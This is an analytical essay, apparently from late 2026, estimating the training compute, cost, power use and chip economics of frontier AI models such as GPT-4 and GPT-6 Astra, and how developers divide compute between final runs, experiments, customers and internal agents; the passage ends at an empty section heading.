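A cluster of a million A100s would have been within the industry's reach. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has roughly 580,000 Blackwells, each with two dies about as large as an A100's, so it holds more large dies than that cluster would need. But the A100 cluster would use nearly all of its chips to train one model with 10²⁷ FLOP, while Colossus 2 could train four such models at once.

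Such a cluster would be harder to run than to buy. At the failure rate Meta saw when it trained Llama 3.1, a run on 1.06 million A100s would stop about every three minutes. Even if saving a checkpoint took only ten seconds, the run would lose about a third of its time to saving and to redoing lost work, compared with about 12% for a run on 132,000 Blackwells. The A100s would therefore fall short of the assumed 35% utilization, so the developer would need still more of them, which would cause more failures. Faster chips made large runs practical partly by keeping the number of chips down, and the 27% does not include that benefit.

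The developer could also keep the cluster small and train for longer. At the same utilization, 25,000 A100s, about as many as OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4, would take more than eleven and a half years.

In practice, developers seem to have both added chips and lengthened runs. If the number of chips and the length of runs had each kept growing at Epoch AI's average rates after GPT-4, but the chips themselves had not improved, a developer in 2026 would be using about 204,000 A100s for 16 months, for a total of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is far longer than the nine months or so after which Epoch AI expects extra time to stop being worthwhile. With Blackwells, training the same model takes 100 days and fewer chips.

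### GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI did not publish the size of either of these runs, so both comparisons depend on estimates. Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP low-precision. Outside estimates of the number of A100s vary, and *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a forum post, gives 15,000 to 25,000. At 35% utilization, 25,000 A100s would have taken about 89 days to complete the run. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the run finished around August 2022.

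OpenAI described Astra as its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company used those GPUs for pretraining, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026) by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. Brockman told Stratechery that the company was not discussing "internal details and architectures".

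Jensen Huang identified the chips as "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) took this to mean 100,000 racks. That would be 7.2 million GPUs, twelve times as many as Colossus 2 has, so Huang must have meant individual GPUs in 72-GPU racks. They could be GB200s or GB300s, which have the same peak speed at 8 and 16 bits.

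To estimate the compute, one has to guess the duration, the precision and the utilization.

Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a training time of 90 to 120 days without a source. Its cost range of $500 million to $1 billion is just 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, so it is not separate evidence for the training time. *GPT 6*, a fact sheet on LifeArchitect.ai, puts the start of training around January 2026 and the end of pretraining around July, which would be about 180 days.

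DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit precision in 2024, and OpenAI could probably do the same two years later. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* also assumes roughly the 8-bit speed for a hypothetical run on 3.7 million GPUs of this kind.

**Utilization.** The imaginary run assumes 30%, and the measurements from Meta and NVIDIA suggest somewhat more.

| | Low | Middle | High |
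|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Peak per GPU | 2,500 trillion FLOP/s (16-bit) | 5,000 trillion (8-bit) | 5,000 trillion (8-bit) |
| Duration | 90 days | 105 days | 180 days |
| Utilization | 30% | 33% | 40% |
| Training compute | 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The high case is the least likely of the three because it combines the longest duration with a share of 8-bit peak that no public run has reached, though "more than 100,000" allows for additional GPUs. All three cases cover only pretraining, and OpenAI has not said how much additional compute reinforcement learning took.

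The next table compares the middle case with GPT-4 factor by factor.

| Factor | GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 25,000 | 100,000 | 4.0× | 32% |
| Peak per GPU (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 5,000 | 16× | 65% |
| Duration | 89 days | 105 days | 1.2× | 4% |
| Utilization | 35% | 33% | 0.94× | −1% |
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 71× | 100% |

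Faster chips account for about two thirds of the growth and extra chips for one third. If OpenAI trained Astra in 16 bits at 35% utilization, its compute would be 7.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and faster chips would still account for more of the growth than extra chips, 57% against 38%. Most of the uncertainty about GPT-4 wouldn't change this order either. If GPT-4 used 15,000 A100s instead of 25,000, the number of chips would have grown 6.7-fold and their 16-bit speed 8-fold. Extra chips would contribute more than faster ones only under a combination of guesses, such as 15,000 A100s for GPT-4 and well over 120,000 GPUs for Astra, and then only at 16 bits.

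### Why this pair reverses the average

Between the end of GPT-4's training and the end of Astra's pretraining, about four years later, the number of chips grew 1.41× a year and their 16-bit speed grew 1.68× a year. These rates are almost exactly the reverse of Epoch AI's averages, which are 1.69× for number and 1.41× for speed.

The timing of OpenAI's purchases explains a good part of the higher rate for speed. GPT-4 finished training about two years after Nvidia launched the A100, and Astra finished pretraining about two years after Blackwell's launch. Because the gap was about the same both times, OpenAI got the full benefit of two new generations. Epoch AI's sample includes many developers who trained on older chips for longer, which lowers the average. Epoch AI also assumes 16-bit arithmetic by default, which lowers measured growth further if developers have switched to 8 bits without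 disclosing it.

The number of chips grew slowly because GPT-4, the starting point, already used so many. It was trained on 25,000 A100s, almost as many chips as the Summit supercomputer had and well above the 16,384 GPUs that Meta used for Llama 3.1 two years later. A comparison of two runs will show less growth in the number of chips than a line fitted through 63 models if the first run used an unusually large cluster.

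OpenAI also had more chips than it used for this run. Huang expects the next model to train on 400,000 GPUs, which Infobae notes could take up the whole Texas complex. That would be 16 times as many chips as GPT-4 used, matching the gain in speed at 8-bit precision. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) found that the largest site that December could do that many runs each month. A company with that much capacity chooses how much of it to use for training one model and uses the rest for experiments and serving users.

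The comparison also depends on whether a chip means a whole GPU or a single die. Astra's pretraining used 200,000 dies, eight times as many as GPT-4's, and each die is only about four times as fast as an A100 at 16 bits. Counted in dies, using more chips contributed more than using faster ones, which again agrees with the average. At 8 bits the two contributed equally, at eight times each. Chip speed was therefore the larger factor between GPT-4 and Astra when counting GPUs as Nvidia sells them, but this is much less clear when counting dies.

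Duration departed most from the average. At 1.53× a year, it would have grown more than fivefold in four years, from GPT-4's 89 days to about 16 months. Even the longest estimate for Astra is only twice GPT-4's duration. By 2026, OpenAI was releasing a new flagship every few months, and a run of more than a year would have started before the company knew what its rivals were doing.

Astra is behind the overall trend because training duration did not grow. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra. If compute had grown 5× a year from GPT-4, it would have reached 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, four times the middle estimate for Astra. At 4.17× a year, it would have reached 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which only the high case for Astra matches. If OpenAI trains its next model on 400,000 of the same GPUs for as long as the middle case assumes, the run will use about 6 × 10²⁷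 FLOP, roughly what the 5× trend predicts for Astra.

Training compute did not rise steadily across OpenAI's models between the two either. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times as much as GPT-4. GPT-5 then used less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that OpenAI chose to improve a smaller model with additional training after pretraining and did not take the time to scale up that additional training. The title's forecast about GPT-6 has come true, since even the low estimate for Astra is nine times the figure for GPT-4.5.

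### Grok 4 and the models of early 2026

The largest runs between GPT-4 and Astra reached a similar scale with other combinations of better chips, more chips and longer runs. The table lists the estimates, which come from different methods. Any of them could easily be off by a factor of two.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, from reported hardware and duration |
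| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, speculative, by comparison with other models |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, rated high-precision |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, from company statements |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Vladimir Nesov, an informed guess |
| GPT-6 Astra, pretraining | 0.6–3.1 × 10²⁷ | Calculated above |

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4, but warns that the figures rest largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague". At the H100's 16-bit peak, that many hours would amount to 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 implies a utilization of 57%, well above anything that developers have reported for a large run. At the 8-bit peak, it implies 29%, which is ordinary. Either xAI trained largely in 8 bits or one of the two estimates is off by a factor of about 1.5.

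Whether faster chips or additional chip-hours contributed more depends on the number format. Training Grok 4 took about 4.6 times as many chip-hours as training GPT-4, on a chip 3.2 times as fast at 16 bits and 6.3 times as fast at 8 bits. Additional chip-hours therefore contributed more at 16 bits, as in Epoch AI's average, while faster chips contributed more at 8 bits.

The early 2026 estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a pretraining run comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. He says the run is "probably Mythos 5", Anthropic's largest model at the time, and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well. Anthropic has not published a figure for Mythos, and the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP that it stated for most of its 2026 models neither confirms nor rules out Nesov's estimate.

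The number is at least feasible for the hardware. A cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents working in 8 bits for 90 days at 40% of peak would perform 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 30%, it would perform 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or half that in 16 bits. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had 300,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025.

If Anthropic trained Mythos on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, it would have needed about 300,000 of them. That is 12 times as many chips as GPT-4 used, and each is about four times as fast as an A100. Astra's pretraining would have reached about the same total compute with a third as many chips, each nearly four times as fast as a Trainium2. In that case, Anthropic would have got most of its growth from using more chips, while OpenAI would have got most of its growth from using faster ones, mainly because of which chips each company could get.

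## What a unit of computation costs in money and power

Astra's pretraining took about 71 times as much arithmetic as GPT-4's but probably cost only about 15 times as much, because each dollar bought more computation. Price-performance measures how much a dollar buys:

price-performance = peak FLOP/s per chip ÷ price per chip

Computation per dollar can improve even while chips get more expensive. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016, and the H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, six times as much. Epoch AI finds that the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar, which would make it about a hundred times as fast as the P100. This figure most likely uses the H100's 8-bit speed, which is 94 times the P100's 16-bit speed. At 16 bits the H100 is only 47 times as fast, so developers who kept training in 16 bits got about eight times as much computation per dollar, roughly half the gain.

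### Why the published rates differ

GPU performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years between 2006 and 2021, according to Epoch AI's study of 470 models from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Its current overview gives about the same pace since the early 2010s, a doubling every 2.5 years, or 32% growth a year. In a newer series, Epoch AI finds growth of 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36 to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years.

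Number formats explain part of the difference. The older study and Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) both use 32-bit speeds, which understate how fast recent chips are in AI training. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues fitted trends to Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and found that speed per dollar grew 31% a year at 32 bits and 41% at 16 bits.

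The newer series also weights chips by what buyers spent on them. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the speed of all the AI chips sold and divides by the money spent, in constant 2025 dollars. It multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so halving the precision counts as progress only if it more than doubles the speed. A new generation raises the average as its share of spending grows, and the effect stops once buyers have switched. Epoch AI's data show this happening with Blackwell:

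| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q1 2025 | 47% | 1.60 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q3 2025 | 72% | 2.27 |
| Q4 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

For a year and a half, price-performance barely changed because buyers spent most of their money on H100s, whose price fell slowly. The GB200 was then 2.5 times as fast as the H100 and cost about a third more. By the last quarter of 2025 most buyers had switched, and the average rose only 2%.

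A trend fitted to these years starts on a flat stretch and ends just after a jump, so it overstates progress over a full cycle. On the same scale, the A100 of 2020 scores 0.63 and the GB300 of 2025 scores 2.3, a 3.7-fold gain, or a doubling about every 2.6 years. The 49% rate describes what buyers got during the switch to Blackwell, but the 2.5-year doubling is a better guide to the long run.

The next jump in performance per dollar depends on what Nvidia charges for Rubin. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 costs about $42,000. Measured by 8-bit speed, Rubin would keep up with the 2.5-year pace at any price below roughly $68,000. For a developer who trains in 16 bits, the limit is about $47,000.

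Price-performance also depends on the seller's margin, which is the main reason Google and Amazon get cheaper computation than Nvidia's customers. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on Epoch AI's scale and Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.4, both far above the GB300. Epoch AI values those chips at roughly what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its profit. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Observer, so its products cost it about a quarter of what customers pay. Priced at cost, a GB300 would score about nine.

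### Computation per watt

Energy efficiency is a chip's FLOP/s divided by the power it draws in watts. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the H100 at up to 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% a year, efficiency doubles about every two years. Recent Nvidia chips have improved more slowly. By Epoch AI's count, the B200 does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, an improvement of about 32% a year.

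Dividing FLOP/s per dollar by FLOP/s per watt gives the watts per dollar spent on chips. The prices below are in 2025 dollars and are derived from Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar figures.

| Chip | Price | 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 16-bit FLOP/s per watt | Watts per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | $7,700 | 2.8 billion | 0.07 trillion | 39 |
| A100 | $13,000 | 24 billion | 0.78 trillion | 31 |
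| H100 (2023) | $32,000 | 31 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| GB200 | $37,000 | 68 billion | 2.1 trillion | 32 |

From the A100 to the GB200, computation per dollar rose 2.8-fold and computation per watt 2.7-fold, so a thousand dollars of chips draws about as much power as it did in 2020. Epoch AI describes the ratio of watts to dollars as roughly flat. But over the longer period from 2007 to 2025, release prices rose 14.8% a year and rated power only 4.6%, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, so watts per dollar fell about 9% a year. Inflation accounts for only a few percentage points of that decline.

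With chip power per dollar flat, power demand grows as fast as spending, however efficient the chips become. At 32 watts per $1,000, buying $100 billion of chips adds 3.2 GW of demand from the chips alone and nearly 8 GW with the rest of the data center. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State.

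Individual sites follow the same pattern. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Efficiency gains of about 1.4× a year account for the difference.

### What a gigawatt buys

A data center needs about 2.44 watts for every watt its GPUs draw, by Epoch AI's estimate for Blackwell. The other parts of the servers multiply the GPU load by 1.53, network switches and management machines by another 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by 1.4. For H100 servers, Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.82 for everything except cooling and losses, which brings the total to about 2.55. With each chip's rated power, these factors give the contents of a 1 GW site:

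| | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power per GPU | 1.8 kW | 2.9 kW | 4.4 kW |
| GPUs | 560,000 | 340,000 | 230,000 |
| 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 9.1 × 10²⁰ |
| H100-equivalents (8-bit) | 560,000 | 860,000 | 2,000,000 |

The Rubin column assumes Blackwell's overhead and the 1,800 W on Nvidia's preliminary data sheet. If Rubin draws the 2,300 W that Tom's Hardware relayed, the site would hold about 180,000 GPUs, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and its 16-bit peak would be lower than with Blackwell. A company with a fixed power supply therefore gains a lot from Rubin if it trains in 8 bits, but little or nothing if it trains in 16.

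The GPUs alone for such a site would cost about $15 billion if they were H100s at their 2025 price, or $13 billion if they were GB200s. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon's New Carlisle site had cost $35 billion in total by the time it had about 1.1 GW of power.

The gain per megawatt is larger for inference than the 1.5× gain in peak ratings shown in the table. NVIDIA (2025) reported ten times as much throughput per megawatt from Blackwell as from the previous generation. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which rates one GB300 as equal to eight H200s, implies four to five times as many agents per megawatt, which is about half of NVIDIA's figure and about three times the gain in peak ratings.

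### What training runs cost

A company that buys chips for a training run still has them afterwards, so the cost of the run is the value the hardware loses while it is in use. Ben Cottier and colleagues used this method, called amortization, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*:

cost of hardware ≈ value at the start × share of value lost per year × length of the run in years

"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. It assumes that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear. At that rate, the cluster was worth about $420 million when OpenAI started the run, about two years after the A100 came out. Over the 89-day run it lost roughly 8% of that, or $33 million. The paper's own estimate is $40 million, including electricity.

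From 2016 to 2023, the cost of frontier runs calculated this way grew 2.4× a year, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1×. AlphaGo Zero, the most expensive run of its time, cost about $600,000 in 2017. Renting the chips for these frontier runs from a cloud company would have cost about twice as much on average. The researchers expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. When Cottier and colleagues added experiments and the pay of research staff for GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models, staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the total, computing hardware for 47 to 65% and energy for only 2 to 6%. Electricity supply can still limit where a company builds.

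OpenAI's training cost appears to have grown more slowly from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra than the 3.5× a year Epoch AI now finds at the frontier. GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million, or $32,000 for each of 25,000 installed A100s, about two and a half times the price of the chip alone. At the same ratio of installed cost to chip price, 100,000 installed Blackwells would cost about $9 billion. Amortizing them over 105 days, starting a little over a year after Blackwell went on sale, and adding electricity gives roughly $600 million for pretraining.

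That is 15 times GPT-4's cost about four years later, or growth of 2× a year. At 3.5× a year, the cost would have reached $6 billion. Cottier and colleagues consider their estimates for individual models accurate only to within a factor of three or four, and the figure for Astra leaves out reinforcement learning, but neither is likely to explain a tenfold gap. Astra's short training run kept both its training compute and its cost below trend. The forecast of a billion-dollar run by 2027 still looks about right.

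### How long a chip stays useful

The 28% annual loss of value is an assumption about how quickly chips become obsolete, which can be checked against how long developers keep using a chip for their largest models. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest of its day. The median was 3.9 years for the V100 and later chips, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across individual designs. Older chips had a median of 2.6 years.

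The median comes from only five designs. Epoch AI left out any chip that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, since developers might use it again, and this could make the typical life look shorter than it is. Using publication dates makes it look longer, because companies often release a model weeks or months after training ends. The H100 came out in October 2022, so a life of 3.9 years would have ended in about September 2026, the month OpenAI released Astra.

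Chips that no longer train the largest models can still train smaller ones or serve users, and how long they remain useful affects company accounts. Under depreciation, a company spreads the cost of a purchase over the years it expects to use it. A $30,000 GPU adds $5,000 a year to expenses over six years or $10,000 a year over three, so a longer expected life raises reported profit without changing the cash spent.

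The investor Michael Burry argued that cloud companies were depreciating hardware over four to six years when they would replace it after two or three. He estimated that correcting this could lower their reported earnings from 2026 onwards by more than $176 billion in total, according to National Law Review. Nvidia replied that customers chose four to six years based on the use and durability they had observed in chips. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumed for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its estimate.

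SiliconANGLE argued that chips can have longer lives because a company can train on a new chip, then move it to inference and later to internal work. It thinks this could extend the chip's life two or three times. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* proposed testing such claims against rental prices. Strong demand for older chips would let owners charge enough to recover their costs, but the price evidence it considered did not support that. It also noted that a chip loses nearly all its value once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output is worth.

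The H100 is a long way from that point. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one costs about 18 cents an hour, including its share of the building's power. SemiAnalysis listed H100 rents of $2.00 to $2.82 an hour in March 2026. Rents would have to fall by more than 90% before switching the chip off saved money. A company short of power could have a reason to retire it earlier, because Rubin does about 3.6 times as much 8-bit arithmetic with the same electricity.

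### Rising rents for old chips

In November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Rents for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, had risen more than 60% since its introduction, Observer reported. Both figures come from Nvidia, which sells the chips, and the Hopper figure is the top of a range that covers only customers who renewed. Even so, the increases are evidence against Burry's argument, which implies that Hopper rents should have been falling.

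In a well-supplied market, better chips hold down the rent of older ones. A GB200 does the work of 2.5 H100s at 8-bit precision, so a customer who could rent a GB200 would pay at most 40% of its rent for an H100. That limit no longer applies when no Blackwells are available. The rise in B300 rents is stronger evidence of scarcity than the Hopper renewals, because chips normally get cheaper after release as supply grows and a successor approaches.

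The renewals also suggest that chips were harder to get than power. If an operator had plenty of Rubins but no spare electricity, it would do better to replace its Hoppers than to rent them out for several more years. The cost and time of converting air-cooled halls for liquid-cooled racks could also explain some of the renewals, though.

Scarcity also changes the price-performance that customers get. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year uses purchase prices and assumes one price for most chips throughout. A company whose Hopper rent doubled on renewal paid twice as much for the same computation. Much of the benefit of better hardware went to those who already owned chips.

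Companies could afford these rents partly because each chip was producing more. Kress said the price of tokens had fallen nearly 60% since May. An operator paying 60% more for a B300 while charging 60% less per token would need to produce four times as many tokens an hour to keep rent at the same share of its revenue. Better software could provide some of that increase. The average price would also fall if customers moved to cheaper models, and the operator would then need a smaller improvement on any one model.

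High rents in 2026 therefore weaken Burry's case about the chips now in use, but they are weaker evidence about those bought since. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* (2026) attributes much of the demand to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and argues that rents for older GPUs would be far lower without them. A GPU bought in 2025 and depreciated over six years has to keep earning until 2031, when it will compete with several newer generations and possibly a much larger supply of chips.

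## Why frontier developers want more chips

OpenAI used only a small part of its chips for its largest training run. The company pretrained GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 Blackwells, or 250,000 H100-equivalents, and it had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Renting the GPUs for the run would have cost $500 million to $1 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that Greg Brockman had testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Pretraining its flagship model accounts for 1 to 2% of that. The other chips run experiments, serve customers and power AI agents that work for OpenAI's own researchers.

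### Final runs and the experiments before them

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, and only about a tenth of that went on the final runs that produced released models. One company in one year is thin evidence. In January 2026, however, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Both publish most of their models, so Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* could estimate the cost of the final runs separately:

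cost of a final run = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization) × price per chip-second

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H800s at 25% utilization takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.5 million at $2.25 per chip-hour. Epoch AI matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later.

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
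| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The percentages are rough estimates. Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 15 to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For reinforcement learning, the main text gives a utilization of 5 to 20% and the appendix 1 to 10%, and the lower range would raise the estimated cost of final runs. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. Still, final runs would reach half of OpenAI's research spending only if the estimate were too low by a factor of five.

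These are shares of spending. Final training runs most likely account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers debug or wait between runs.

The remaining money pays for trial runs at several scales, synthetic training data and models that are never released. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has argued that a developer needs these experiments before it commits to a long pretraining run, according to Transformer. A mistake in the training recipe could waste months of computing on 100,000 GPUs. Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, and Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to learn from. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, so the evidence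 is inconclusive.

### Customers and the developer's own agents

Research takes at least half of the compute budget at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI figures below combine Epoch AI's estimates with press reports of OpenAI's cloud bills. The Anthropic figures come from its IPO filing, though Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates part of the breakdown.

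| Developer and period | Compute spending | Share for training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | at least 52% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $9.0 billion | at least 66% |

Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the two half-years, yet the share of its compute spending that went to serving customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%. Efficiency gains explain part of the fall, and a shortage of compute explains some of it too. Anthropic reported that customers wanted more than it could supply, and it spent nothing on serving the requests it turned away.

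The research share also includes inference for AI agents that do research and engineering, a use that barely existed a few years ago. Anthropic had about 30,000 such agents running on its main internal platform at any moment in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at the company's list prices, up 62% from September. At the high end, it was $23,000 a day.

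If half of the list price is profit margin, as Epoch AI guesses for GPT models, the median researcher's agents use $1,200 of computation a day. That is enough to rent 10 to 15 Blackwells around the clock, depending on whether rents are from 2025 or 2026. A few thousand employees working this way would use tens of thousands of GPUs, not counting those used for training.

According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May, which means usage doubled about every six weeks. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson found slightly faster growth in the spending data. Neither pace can last long, because twelve monthly doublings would bring the median researcher's spending to nearly $10 million a day.

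### Scaling laws as a reason to buy chips

The case for ever larger training runs is that more compute lowers a model's prediction error by a predictable amount, lower error makes the model more useful, a more useful model brings in more revenue, and that revenue pays for more chips.

Scaling laws support the opening claim. They are formulas that researchers fit to many small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

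loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and 1.69 is the floor, the part that no amount of scaling removes because text is not fully predictable. They also found that a developer gets the lowest loss for a given amount of compute with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Combining that ratio with the rule that training takes 6 × N × D FLOP gives the loss for any size of run.

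| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3's scale) | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 1.96 | 0.27 |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 160 billion | 3.2 trillion | 1.88 | 0.19 |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 500 billion | 10 trillion | 1.83 | 0.14 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 trillion | 32 trillion | 1.79 | 0.10 |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | 5 trillion | 100 trillion | 1.76 | 0.07 |

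Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss by about 29%. Because this trend is smooth, a developer can estimate what a bigger run will achieve before paying for it. To keep improving this way, the developer has to multiply its number of chips, since adding the same number each year yields smaller and smaller gains.

Hoffmann and colleagues' runs stayed below about 10²⁴ FLOP, so most of the table is extrapolation. The floor and the other constants depend on the training text and the model design. The bottom row also requires 100 trillion tokens, and good text on that scale is hard to find. Developers now rarely publish the loss of their largest models, so outsiders cannot check the curve at the scales that matter most.

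### The 2025 turn away from larger pretraining

A lower loss may not make a model more useful. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used roughly ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 if OpenAI followed its custom of increasing compute tenfold for each half-step in the version number. Epoch AI estimates about three times. By the formula above, a tenfold increase should have cut the loss above the floor by about 29%, and a threefold increase by about 15%. Yet Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and he called this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. Grok 4 was not a clear success for scaling either, since reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

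Pretraining loss averages a model's prediction errors over all kinds of text, but customers pay for particular skills, such as writing working code. In 2025, reinforcement learning improved those skills for a small fraction of the cost of a larger pretraining run, so OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI was also short of chips. You estimated that it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of them for three months. He thought that would have been "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also had to serve users and run experiments. On this account, OpenAI put off a larger run because it could not spare the chips.

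The easy gains from reinforcement learning shrank as developers scaled it up. By the autumn of 2025, training after pretraining had become nearly as expensive as pretraining, according to *Transformer*, and Epoch AI's researchers doubted that it could keep growing so fast for much more than another year. Josh You did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. Very large runs probably returned sooner, since the best estimates for Astra and Claude Mythos 5 are both above 10²⁷ FLOP.

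Astra came out in September. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March, though OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Scale was also not the only change, since the researchers who pretrained Astra named several central ideas behind it and credited all of them to people. The record of 2025 and 2026 supports the claim that extra compute helps when the training recipe is good enough to use it, which is weaker than what the scaling laws alone suggest. Finding that recipe also takes many chips.

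### Revenue and the chips it pays for

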